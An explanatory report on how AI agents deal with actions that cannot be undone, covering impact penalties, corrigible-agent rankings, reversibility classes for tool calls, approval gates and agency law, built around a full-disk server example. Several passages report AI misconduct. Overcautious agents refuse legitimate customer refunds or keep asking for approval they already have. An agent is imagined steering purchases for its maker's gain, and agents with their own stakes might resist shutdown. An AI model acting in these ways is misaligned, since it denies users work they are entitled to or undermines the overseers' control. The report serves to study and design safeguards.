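Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which people had labelled the choices that involved harm, deception, theft and similar wrongs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The default was whichever available choice involved the fewest violations. These are the averages for ten runs of one game:

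| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |

At the loosest target, violations fell by about two-fifths with no clear loss of reward. At the strictest, the agent lost most of its advantage over always choosing the default. The game came with labels for what counts as a wrong, but a designer would have to supply these for an office agent. The penalty also counts an action as a deviation when the overseers like it much better than the default.

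Overman and Bayati say that their method controls the long-run rate of violations and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after a violation, which is reasonable for rude emails, where the tenth matters about as much as the first. But an agent could delete a firm's only archive and still be well within its 5% target for violations.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids most of the trade-off by ranking the objectives of a corrigible agent, meaning one that is open to correction and shutdown by people. Deferring to humans ranks first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding impact and, last, pursuing the task. The task reward has an upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that no task reward can make up for breaching a higher objective. The impact objective is a version of attainable utility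 that compares averages over all the states the agent thinks it might be in, so it works for an agent that can't see everything.

Applied strictly, such a ranking would stop an agent from making an omelette on its own initiative, because breaking eggs is an impact and avoiding impact ranks above completing the task. Nayebi proves that, in his basic model, an agent with exactly these objectives does best by waiting for a human, who can then let it act or switch it off. For an agent that learns the objectives imperfectly, he proves an upper limit on the chance of failure, and that limit rises with the size of the errors. He extends the result to agents that create other agents, which is relevant to the loophole that Naiff and Goel describe. How well these mathematical results apply to a real system depends on how accurately it can learn what counts as deference, truth or impact. Nayebi regards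 that as an ordinary machine-learning problem of gathering the right data, but for impact it includes telling oxygen from poison, as in the chemical plant example.

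## How are AI agents' actions sorted by whether they can be undone?

Impact penalties change the score that an agent tries to maximise, which is mainly a job for its developers. A firm that buys an office agent usually can't change the score, but it controls the tools the agent uses. To use a tool, the agent sends a request, known as a *tool call*, which ordinary software can check and then carry out, refuse or refer to a person.

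The software needs a way to identify risky requests. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets suppliers attach hints to their tools. A hint can indicate that a tool only reads data, may destroy something or deals with the outside world. The hints don't cover whether a firm could correct a mistake, who could do so or what it would cost. In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed more detailed labels.

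### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five *Reversibility Classes*. The examples below are tools the paper classifies. Git is a program that keeps successive versions of files, usually computer code.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing | Viewing pending changes in Git | Act freely |
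| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Saving a set of changes in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
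| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the result or make up for it | Running a command that alters a database | Never act alone |

A user can still authorise an R4 action. The label means only that the agent should not take one on its own initiative.

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Suppose an agent overwrites a price list on a firm's shared drive. First, a full record of the old list must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made just before the change. Second, the agent's account must already be able to restore the old list without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen the new list or acted on it. A log of every old price would meet the first condition, but it would not help an agent that could no longer write to the file. Restoring the file would not cancel an order that a customer had already placed at the wrong price.

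An R2 action can leave something behind after it is undone. For example, one of the database tools can create a table that numbers its rows automatically, and deleting that table leaves an empty bookkeeping table. Hardly anyone would mind, but the database is not exactly as it was. An action counts as R2 only if the user accepts the difference and the cost is limited and known in advance, so a refund button alone is not enough.

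An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. A tool that nobody has classified counts as R4, unless the firm trusts the supplier's hints. A firm can lower the class of an action by adding a safeguard, such as software that copies a private file before each edit. The software must confirm the copy before the edit goes ahead. If the copy fails, the edit keeps its original class. No safeguard can lower the class of a disclosure, because a backup does not erase what the recipient has learned.

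The agent whose disk fills up at three in the morning could free the same space by deleting the old backups or by moving them to another disk. Deleting them would be R4 if they were the only copies. Moving them could be R1, provided the agent had checked the copies and could write them back.

The classes do not measure harm. A bank may refund a mistaken payment within a week, which arguably makes the payment compensable, but the customer may miss the rent in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not want the classes to replace limits on severity or on what the agent is authorised to do.

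### Do the labels hold up?

The registry that accompanies the classes puts 333 of its 536 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that can change anything are therefore in R4, the class whose tools an agent should never use alone.

Waghmare and Sufi work at Two Much Labs, a company in Singapore that publishes the classes, the registry and the software that applies them, so they were testing their own product. They drafted the registry with AI assistance and still treat its entries as drafts. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, but AI had proposed nearly all the ratings, and he approved most of them in batches. He left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Both researchers say the review does not amount to independent agreement.

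The mismatches were mostly in the middle of the scale. Sufi's ratings matched 58 of the 68 labels in R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 in the classes between them. He agreed with one of the 31 R1 labels and rated the other 30 tools R2 or higher. By default, the software asks a person before any action in R2 or above, so 38 of the 148 ratings would change whether the agent has to ask, nearly always by requiring it to ask.

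The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so it does not show that a quarter of the whole registry is mislabelled. Nor can one reviewer working from AI suggestions settle which label is right. But the result suggests that harmless and irrevocable actions are fairly easy to recognise, while the middle classes, which the scheme adds to a simple division between safe and unsafe, are much harder to apply.

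Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Suppose an agent changes the status of a task in a shared system, and the system emails everyone who follows that task. The published rules ignore such incidental notifications and consider only whether the agent can change the status back. A reviewer who counts the emails will classify the change as a disclosure.

One label for each tool may also be too coarse. Whether closing a tab can be undone, for example, depends on the page, the browser and how the user tries to recover the draft. The researchers typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, which they had to test by a different method. It did not restore unsaved text in a richer editor in any of the three. When the page saved every keystroke, the text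 came back in all three browsers after the tab was closed, but not in Chromium or Firefox when the researchers restarted the browser with a separate user profile.

The suppliers' own hints do not solve the problem. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into classes, and 118 of those classes differed from the registry's. For 61 of these tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask. The results of the review make it hard to know how often the registry was right and the hint was wrong.

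### How often would the agent have to ask?

A cautious agent is of little use if it interrupts its user too often. To estimate how often their software would do so, Waghmare and Sufi worked out where it would have paused in 2,158 recorded runs from two existing tests of AI agents. One test simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The other places agents in settings such as banking and office work, and hides malicious instructions in the material they read. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, produced all the runs.

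Once the agent had read any data, the software also treated every action that could send information out as R4, unless the firm had approved the destination. This included visiting a web page, because the page's address can carry private information to whoever runs the site.

| Rule for pausing | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attacks caught, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
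| Before any action that writes or changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes, with the check on outgoing data | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

The five classes caught 11 more attacks than the simple rule about writing, with only nine extra pauses, but all 11 came from treating web visits as suspicious. Without that, the classes caught the same number of attacks as the simple rule and caused almost the same number of pauses, so the distinctions between R1, R2, R3 and R4 made hardly any difference in this test.

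The 29 attacks also leave out 18 of the 47 runs in which the hidden instructions succeeded, because the researchers could not tell which action was responsible in those runs. A pause might not prevent an attack either, since a hurried user might approve the malicious request.

Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, it could have finished only 119 under the classes without pausing to ask anybody. The researchers had expected the classes to reduce the number of requests, but report that they did not. Saving a copy before editing a file removed only one pause from the ordinary runs. Many of these runs were conversations with a simulated customer who was there to answer. If an agent working overnight paused at a similar rate, most of its jobs would still be waiting in the morning.

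Frequent requests can also make approvals worthless, because people stop reading the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks should describe their agents, proposes that a bank may claim a person approves every material action only if its records show that reviewers take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers nearly always click yes, the bank would have to classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help when uncertain. The draft also suggests occasionally adding harmless but wrong proposals to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

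### When undoing an action destroys later work

Even a restorable action may become harder to undo after other people have built on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by letting an agent edit a text file, having someone else edit the file afterwards in some of the tests, and then trying to remove the agent's edit. They compared three methods: restoring the saved copy of the whole file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and merging the versions to remove the agent's edit and keep the rest. The results were the same for all four versions of the test file.

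| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

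Restoring the saved copy, which is what most people would mean by "undo", was the only method that destroyed anything. Merging worked best, but when both edits changed the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict.

The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted both. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared the two states would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

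When a colleague had committed after the agent, Git's standard command for undoing the latest commit undid the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. A simple check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

These were small tests on artificial files, and the researchers always finished the colleague's edit before starting the recovery. They did not test two people changing a file at once, which would probably be harder. The classification software does not perform the recoveries. The researchers wrote the merging and checking procedures for the experiment, so a firm that relied on an R1 label would have to supply its own.

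Under these tests, a label attached to an action in advance can become wrong. An overwritten file may be fully restorable at midnight but not by nine the next morning, after three colleagues have worked on the new version. A firm could put a time limit on R1 labels or check for later changes before every undo. The longer the user is away, the more likely it is that someone has built on what the agent did.

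This difficulty also affects a theory about users who change their minds halfway through a task. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes. *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, leave the world as it was. *Reversible* actions can be undone exactly, *compensable* ones can be made up for, but with some loss, and *irreversible* ones can be neither undone nor made up for. Their main conclusion is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If an agent has already settled a payment and the user then decides against it, no planning will satisfy the new request.

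This conclusion follows directly from the definitions, as the short proof shows, so it is more a useful way of looking at the problem than a discovery. It implies that a firm can make its agents more adaptable by changing their tools, such as adding a way to cancel a booking, or by leaving irreversible steps until the end. The paper's measure of a task's adaptability, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, seems less useful because an agent may call its one irreversible tool ten times or never.

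When the user changes the instructions, the method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new ones. It goes back to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed and continues from there. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks such as planning an event, the method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Another language model rated the results 3.07 out of 5 for quality, against 3.17 for starting again, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

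That is a large saving with almost no loss of quality, but the simulations involved only one user and one agent. Zhai and colleagues give creating a file as an example of a reversible action, since the agent can delete it. Under the database test, however, deleting the file is no longer an exact inverse of creating it if somebody else has since put something into it.

### Should an agent refuse whatever it cannot undo?

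A system can also check whether each action can be undone before the agent takes it, rather than labelling whole tools. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a system for agents in simulated customer service. For each tool that changes something, a person first records which other tool could reverse the change or make up for it, how confident they are of this, and how much would be lost. When the agent proposes an action, the software looks for a complete sequence of steps to undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1.

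An exact inverse scores whatever confidence the person gave it. Some undoing steps work only under a condition, such as a time limit, and score zero if the condition does not hold. A compensating step loses points for its cost:

score = confidence × (1 − loss)

Suppose a booking can be reversed only by cancelling it for a fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the step scores 0.81. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software refuses the action if that score is below 0.8, so it would allow the booking with the lower fee and refuse the other. Actions that use something up permanently or affect the outside world score zero.

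Kang and colleagues tried the system with six models in three settings. In the airline setting, four of the six models completed more tasks, and their scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But performance improved in only eight of the 18 model-setting combinations, and the model that had done best without the system did worse with it in all three settings. The biggest losses were in the shop setting, where one model's average fell from 0.455 to 0.213 and the system blocked its attempts to process returned goods 150 times.

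Customers often ask to return things, and a shop assistant who refused because a refund can't be undone would soon be dismissed. The software could not take account of what the customer wanted. Caution about irreversible acts is supposed to protect a person's choice, and someone who asks for such an act has already made that choice. Irreversibility is a reason for the agent not to decide alone, but it is a poor reason to refuse a person who has already decided.

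It is also unclear whether the search for an undo sequence produced the gains. In one version of the airline test, the software had no undo steps to choose from and refused almost every change. The model improved by 0.087 in that version, compared with 0.080 with the full system in the same series of tests. A rule that refused every change might have worked as well. The experiment also never carried out any of the undo sequences, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

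The finance draft avoids the problem with refunds by separating what an action is from whether a given agent may take it. Hsu and colleagues, who include a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, list twelve classes of action. These range from reading data, drafting, writing internal notes and contacting customers to moving money, filing reports with regulators, changing access rights and creating other agents. Placing a temporary hold on a card is partially reversible, while releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. The bank lists which classes each agent may and may not use.

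An irreversible act can be on the permitted list. A bank must report suspicious transactions, for example, even if it cannot withdraw the report. The draft's last two classes, access rights and the creation of other agents, are included mainly because they can expand what the agent can do next, which makes them risky even when they are technically reversible. The draft also covers cases where several agents together do what none may do alone, as when one looks up account details, another prepares a payment and a third submits it. The bank therefore has to classify the combined action.

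These schemes can disagree even about a simple email, because they differ on what counts as recovery. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Hsu and colleagues rate contacting a customer as hard to reverse, and Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to an outsider in R4. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it would not undo the disclosure if the email contained someone's medical records.

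### What should an agent do when nobody answers?

Companies that develop models also give them rules about irreversible acts. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to take care over side effects that would be hard to reverse. It also wanted them to keep longer independent work within a scope agreed with the user that covers which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop to ask.

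Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals more directly with absent users. Waiting for a reply during a long task can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for a way to ask someone, or make clear, reversible choices, and keep working in the meantime. But it should be especially careful about destructive actions, because stopping to ask is usually most worthwhile just before one.

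Such rules are more flexible than a table of classes because the model can consider whose file it is and what the user said earlier. But they depend on the model's judgement of what is hard to reverse, which may be wrong in the cases that matter.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that the usual tests discourage this kind of caution. A test that rewards only finished tasks credits an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly, while an agent that stops to ask may run out of turns and get no credit. They also cite a finding that some tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

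They recommend *informed abstention*, in which the agent pauses before a particular step, names what is missing and does something about it. They describe three kinds of gap:

- The request may lack a necessary detail. If a user asks the agent to give Sarah a bonus and the firm employs two Sarahs, the agent should ask which one.
- The agent may be unable to confirm a fact. After restarting a server, it should check that the server is running before reporting success, and hand over to a person if it cannot tell.
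- The user may not have authorised the step. Before paying a $5,000 bonus, the agent should state exactly what it is about to do and get approval.

The test of this idea used 144 simulated requests in personnel and computer administration. In 120 of them something was missing and the agent should have paused. In the other 24 the user had explicitly authorised the action. With no safety instructions, GPT-4o paused or blocked the action in 64 of the 120 risky cases and carried out 19 of the 24 authorised ones. With general instructions to be careful, it paused or blocked the action in 100 risky cases but carried out only one authorised action. It kept asking for confirmation that it already had. Some other models were not affected in this way, and GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models became both more careful and more useful.

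The researchers then added software that checked each tool call before it ran, with a separate model judging whether the user had given permission. With this check, GPT-4o stopped 108 of the risky actions and carried out 22 of the authorised ones. All seven models tested stopped between 87.5% and 91% of the risky actions. This is good evidence that instructions alone are unreliable, but the software may not account for all of the improvement. The models in this version of the test also received an extra sentence telling them not to ask again once the user had agreed, which directly addresses GPT-4o's difficulty.

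Pausing was the right answer in every risky case, so the test does not cover situations where waiting causes damage. An agent watching a database that will fail when its disk is full may not be able to wait until morning. It could still pause the job that is filling the disk, since pausing is easy to undo and deletes nothing. The three kinds of gap help the agent decide when not to go ahead, but it also needs a safe alternative.

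Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that people should work out which of an agent's actions can be undone before they stop watching it. A user who approves each step can catch mistakes. Once the agent works alone, the user depends on permissions, records, checks and ways of repairing damage that somebody else has built. The firm that runs the agent saves time, but the people affected by an error may have to discover and prove it themselves.

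One study examined how clearly 63 public documents, mostly research papers, described AI agents. Forty were clear about the tools the agents used, and 37 about the records of their actions. Only six made it clear when a check took place, two described a way of recovering from a mistake, and one described how an affected person could challenge an action. One person did most of the coding, and the researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the figures are not estimates for agents in general. Firms may also have recovery plans that they do not publish.

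Shi and DiFranzo want firms to decide before deployment whether the effects of each type of action can be reversed, compensated for or paused, judging by the consequences. A programmer can restore an old version of some software in seconds, but customers who have already installed the faulty version will still have it. If repair is impossible, the firm should say so and put a stronger check before the action.

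An agent should check with the user before it takes an action that can't be undone. Before buying a non-refundable ticket, for example, it should show the user the exact itinerary, the final price and the travellers' names. A general question such as "Shall I proceed?" doesn't give the user enough information to decide.

An agent's action may also affect people other than the user. If an agent cancels a family's booking, the other travellers may never have used the agent or seen what it was asked to do. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action a reference number, so that people in their position can find out what happened, who is responsible and how to have it corrected. This would serve some of the same purposes as the notices and accounts that statutes require from a person who sells another's goods, but it would reach people who never dealt with the agent.

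## Do the legal rule and the AI rules agree?

Several scholars use agency law as a guide to governing AI agents. They write mostly about ordinary delegation, where the user gives vague instructions but can still answer questions, rather than about emergencies.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The user has not chosen the website or the products, so the agent has to use its discretion. A human agent must make a reasonable guess at what the principal wants, and sometimes has a duty to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, which would make them more likely to ask.

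Kolt also cites a legal rule about emergencies, but it concerns *subagents*, the helpers an agent appoints. A human agent normally needs some sign that the principal agrees to a helper. Under the 2006 third edition of the *Restatement of Agency*, she can appoint one without that sign if she has to protect the principal's interests in an emergency and cannot feasibly reach him. Kolt thinks this rule might be adapted for AI agents that create other agents. That would help settle who may do the work, but not whether the work may include destroying something.

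In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law to identify harms that engineers should prevent, but do not want courts to apply it directly to software. They explain *implied authority*, which covers whatever an agent reasonably understands her instructions to include. Suppose an assistant has from 3 p.m. until 9 a.m. the next day to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away. Desai and Riedl think she could probably pay $150 for a well-known courier, even though two others charge $100 and $75. But her employer had asked for the delivery, and an agent that discovers a danger nobody has mentioned has much less guidance about what it may do.

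*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives agency of necessity one sentence in its account of agency law. It describes the doctrine as a narrow category that does not depend on the principal's consent, and cites the salvaged wheat case, which the House of Lords decided on the law of bailment.

The comparison below is this report's own. It argues by analogy, applying the legal rules and technical methods already described to an invented example. No court decision or experiment supports it.

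### A full disk at one in the morning

A small online shop uses an AI agent to look after the server that holds its order database. At one in the morning, the agent finds that the disk will be full by four, when the database will stop taking orders. The shop's owner is on a flight and cannot answer messages until nine. The shop takes about $300 an hour overnight, so a stoppage from four to nine would cost it $1,500 in sales. The agent has four options:

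- It can wait for the owner.
- It can move old logs, which are records of what the server has done, to a spare disk.
- It can buy more storage for $40.
- It can delete old backups, which are the only copies of the shop's earlier records.

Suppose a human night manager had the agent's job. She should message the owner and anyone he left in charge, because she should not act if a more suitable person is available. If nobody answers, she can't assume that waiting is safe, because the shop has put the server in her care. The salvors in Manila likewise would have owed damages if they had left the wheat in the rain. She should move the logs, because that would prevent the loss, cost nothing and leave the owner free to put them back.

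If there were no spare disk, she could reasonably spend $40 to save $1,500 in sales, but it would matter how she paid. If she used her own card, she could probably claim the money back, as the salvors did. If she used the shop's card, she would be making a contract for the owner and would need authority. She might have implied authority to keep the server running, or meet the conditions for agency of necessity. If neither applied, she could have to pay the $40 herself. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is authorized to spend $100, spends $150 and has to pay the extra $50.

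An AI agent makes every purchase on somebody else's account, so it can't pay first and claim the money back later, as the salvors did. Each purchase therefore raises the stricter question of whether the agent can bind the account holder.

The night manager would have most trouble justifying the deletion. The backups are in no more danger than the furniture in Miklos's house. She has a better argument than Miklos, since deleting them would save other property of the same owner, and shipmasters were allowed to sell part of a cargo to complete a voyage. But the deletion isn't necessary while she can move the logs or buy storage. Even if she could do neither, she would have to weigh the backups against $1,500 in sales. If there were a 1% chance that deleting them would make the shop lose a $200,000 tax dispute, the deletion would cost it $2,000 on average, and waiting would be better. She can't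 know the odds, but the owner might, and she can ask him when he lands at nine.

### The same night with an impact penalty

*Relative reachability* penalises an agent for states it can no longer reach. Suppose the designer describes the shop by whether the orders from four to nine, the old backups and the $40 are each intact or lost, which gives eight combinations. The agent can lose any of them but can't get them back, so it can reach all eight combinations while everything is intact and only four once one thing is lost. The logs never count as lost, because the agent can restore them from the spare disk.

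The baseline is the four combinations without the orders, which the agent could still reach at nine if it did nothing. If it moves the logs, it can reach all eight, so there is no penalty. If it buys storage, it can no longer reach the two baseline combinations in which the $40 is unspent, so the penalty is 2/8, or 0.25. Deleting the backups also puts two baseline combinations out of reach, so its penalty is 0.25 too.

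The method therefore favors moving the logs, as the law does, but it treats spending $40 and destroying the shop's earlier records as equally bad. If there is no spare disk and keeping the database running earns the agent 2 points, the agent would be equally willing to buy storage or delete the backups at any weight below 8, and would do neither at any weight above 8. To make it prefer buying storage, the designer would have to give the backups extra weight, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested for states that people value.

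*Attainable utility preservation* depends on the extra goals the designer chooses. Suppose there are four, and the agent estimates how well it could do on each at nine o'clock, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Extra goal | Wait | Move logs | Buy storage | Delete backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process the orders from four to nine | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Look up the earlier records | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
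| Look up the old logs | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Spend the $400 storage budget | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Compared with waiting, moving the logs adds 10 for the orders and subtracts 1 because the logs are slower to fetch. If the penalty counts gains and losses alike, the average change is 11/4, or 2.75, nearly all of it from saving the orders. If the penalty counts only losses, the average is 0.25. Buying storage gives the same two figures because $40 is a tenth of the budget. If the budget were $800, buying storage would have the lower penalty, so the agent would spend the $40 even though the spare disk was free.

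Deleting the backups gives an unweighted penalty of 5 if all changes count and 2.5 if only losses count. Either version can produce sensible behaviour, but the designer has more room for error in choosing the weight when only losses count. Suppose again that keeping the database running earns 2 points, and that the designer wants the agent to rescue it by moving the logs or buying storage, but never by deleting the backups. The weight must then be between 0.4 and about 0.73 if all changes count, but can be anywhere from 0.8 to 8 if only losses count.

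These figures compare the results at nine o'clock. If the agent compared them only one minute ahead, its penalty for moving the logs at one would be very small, because it could wait a minute and still move them in time. The large penalty would appear only at the last moment when the rescue was still possible. The longer comparison, which protected the off switch in the tests by Turner and colleagues, therefore also penalizes the agent for the rescue.

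### The same night with an approval gate

Under Waghmare and Sufi's *Reversibility Classes*, moving the logs can be R1, so the agent may do it and tell the owner afterwards, but deleting the backups is R4.

Buying storage is R2 if the supplier gives refunds on known terms. The agent must ask first unless the owner has approved a budget. If there is no spare disk, no approved budget and nobody answers the agent's request, the shop loses $1,500 in sales to avoid an unauthorised $40 purchase. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes limits for banks that depend on the amount and the risk as well as on reversibility. Such limits could allow a small purchase, but the paper leaves the thresholds to later work.

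The result also depends on the labels. If the firm followed Sufi's own ratings, which were stricter for nearly all the R1 tools, the agent might have to ask before moving the logs as well. It would also have to ask before moving them with an unclassified tool.

| Option | Night manager under the law | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty, all changes | Attainable utility penalty, losses only | Approval gate |
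|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | If a careful owner would accept the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | No check |
| Move logs | First choice | 0 | 2.75 | 0.25 | R1: act, then report |
| Buy storage | If she cannot move the logs | 0.25 | 2.75 | 0.25 | R2: ask, or stay within budget |
| Delete backups | Only if nothing else works and the orders clearly matter more | 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 | R4: never alone |

### Protecting an owner and protecting a state

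The law and the AI rules all favour moving the logs over deleting the backups, but for different reasons. A court would consider what the owner can still decide, whereas an impact penalty measures a change in the state of the world or in what the agent can do.

Suppose the agent moves the logs to a disk for which only it has the password. Its penalty is small because it can still read the logs and put them back, but the owner can't reach them at all. The conditions for R1 could miss this too, because they concern the agent's own ability to restore the earlier state. The railway company's treatment of Swaffield's horse was conservatory partly because Swaffield could fetch the horse himself.

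The opposite problem arises when the job ends. Giving the passwords back to the owner reduces what the agent can do, which counts as an impact under attainable utility, even though giving the property back is the main thing a holder should do.

The owner's known wishes can also change the legal answer without changing the penalty. Suppose customers have asked the shop to erase their old data, and last week the owner told the agent to delete the backups by Friday. A night manager given that instruction could lawfully delete them tonight. The agent's penalty for deleting them would stay the same unless the designer had allowed for the instruction. The gate would let the agent proceed only if the software recognised the instruction as authority.

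Suppose a lawyer has told the shop to leave its logs exactly where they are because of a lawsuit. Moving them would still be restorable, would incur no penalty under relative reachability and could still be R1. But it would go against the owner's known wishes, and a night manager who knew about the lawsuit would be wrong to do it. She should buy the storage instead, though every method in the table rates that no better than moving the logs.

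### The cost of waiting

A person who looks after someone else's property can be liable for doing nothing, and under some statutes even for failing to sell spoiling goods. Approval gates have no equivalent rule against inaction, because they check only the actions an agent proposes. An agent that lets the database stop calls no tool, so the gate has nothing to check.

A penalty with an inaction baseline is zero by definition when the agent waits, so the agent rescues the database only if its task reward makes that worthwhile. In the example, the designer had included 2 points for keeping the database running. If the agent's only task were to answer customers' emails, relative reachability would not penalize moving the logs, but it would not reward it either. If the agent also lost a fraction of a point for each action, it would let the disk fill up.

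The law also distinguishes between these two agents. A night manager in charge of the server has a duty to look after it. A temporary worker who answers emails and notices the warning is closer to the passer-by with the tarpaulin, and English law would not normally require her to act. She would still be free to move the logs, and most owners would be glad if she did.

The designer could penalize waiting by comparing every outcome with the starting state. At one o'clock, the agent can reach all eight combinations in the example. If it waits, it can reach only four of them at nine, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. The penalty for moving the logs is still zero. The agent now has a reason to save the orders, even if its reward doesn't include them.

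But the agent would also resist changes the owner wants. Suppose the shop runs a program at two every morning that deletes backups once they are a year old. Compared with the state of the files at one o'clock, each deleted backup is a loss, so the agent has a reason to stop the program, even though the owner set it up and would be annoyed to find it switched off. A night manager would know that the owner had ordered the deletion, so she would easily tell it from a disaster.

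Counting gains as impact also penalizes the agent for the rescue itself, whereas a holder can usually recover the cost of saving goods. The closest parallel is the wartime flour case, in which the shipowner could not charge for the voyage because the master was saving the ship as well. A similar overlap occurs if the AI agent runs on the server it is rescuing. Moving the logs would keep the agent running too, so a designer who counted only gains in the agent's own survival or power would still penalize it for the rescue. In the flour case, though, the master did nothing wrong by sailing home, and the only question was who should pay for the voyage.

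The rules also treat an owner's silence differently. Under the English statute on uncollected goods, a holder who has given proper notice can sell once the deadline passes, but under an approval gate, an unanswered request never becomes permission. The gate is more like the rule that a holder should ask a judge for an order before selling. A judge will eventually decide, though, while the owner may still be unreachable when the disk fills up.

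### When other people become involved

The law and the AI rules agree most closely about acts that affect third parties. The fur dealer who had resold the furs could not put things back as they were alone, and neither could an agent once an outsider has acted on its work.

In the full-disk case, for example, the agent might try at four o'clock to get the database working again by restoring yesterday's copy. That could return the database to its exact earlier state, but customers who had ordered since then would still have their confirmations, and some would have paid. The shop would have obligations that its records no longer showed.

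The agreement has limits, because the law can sometimes reverse a transfer that looks final. An owner can usually get her goods back from the buyer after an unauthorised sale, but not after a lawful one. But if an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file, the file is gone whether or not the agent had authority to delete it.

A third party may also know more about an AI agent's authority than a buyer knows about a human seller's. Desai and Riedl point out that software can require proof of the agent's authority before a transaction goes through. The storage supplier, for example, can check that the shop's account is valid and the payment is within the account's limit. The supplier can't tell whether the disk is full, but it doesn't need to if the owner approved purchases of this size in advance.

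An agent's access to an account doesn't establish that it should use it. Blycha and colleagues argue that a firm's own controls may settle which resources the agent can use without settling the legal authority under which it acts. The night agent may well have permission to delete backups because it needs to remove expired ones, but that doesn't give it authority to delete every backup, just as a key to the stockroom doesn't give an employee authority to sell the stock.

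### An agent with nothing to lose

The legal rule works partly through the threat of having to pay. The innkeeper who sold the abandoned car lost money by doing so, and other innkeepers could learn from the case. An AI agent has no assets to lose. Kolt adds that giving an agent money or freedom to care about could backfire, because the agent would then have interests that might conflict with its user's, and possibly a reason to resist being shut down.

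He also thinks that harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence, whereas agency law developed largely to control the motives of human agents. People would suspect the motives of a dealer who sold furs he could easily have stored, but an AI agent that deleted the backups when a spare disk was available probably had not found the disk.

But the company behind the agent may have a financial motive. Desai and Riedl imagine an agent that buys a phonograph for $350 when another seller offers the same model for $300, because the agent's company has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user had allowed up to $450 and may never find out. Similarly, a company that sells both the agent and the storage would gain if the agent bought the $40 storage instead of using the free spare disk. The owner would see a reasonable bill and a working database. The temptation that worried judges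 in the sale cases would then arise even when the agent was preserving the property.

Someone else can be liable even when the agent isn't. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Desai and Riedl fear that treating software as an independent agent would encourage more companies to make this argument. Kolt warns that agency law could make matters worse if courts applied it naively. A person's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control they had over the agent, so a firm that gave its agent more freedom might be less liable.

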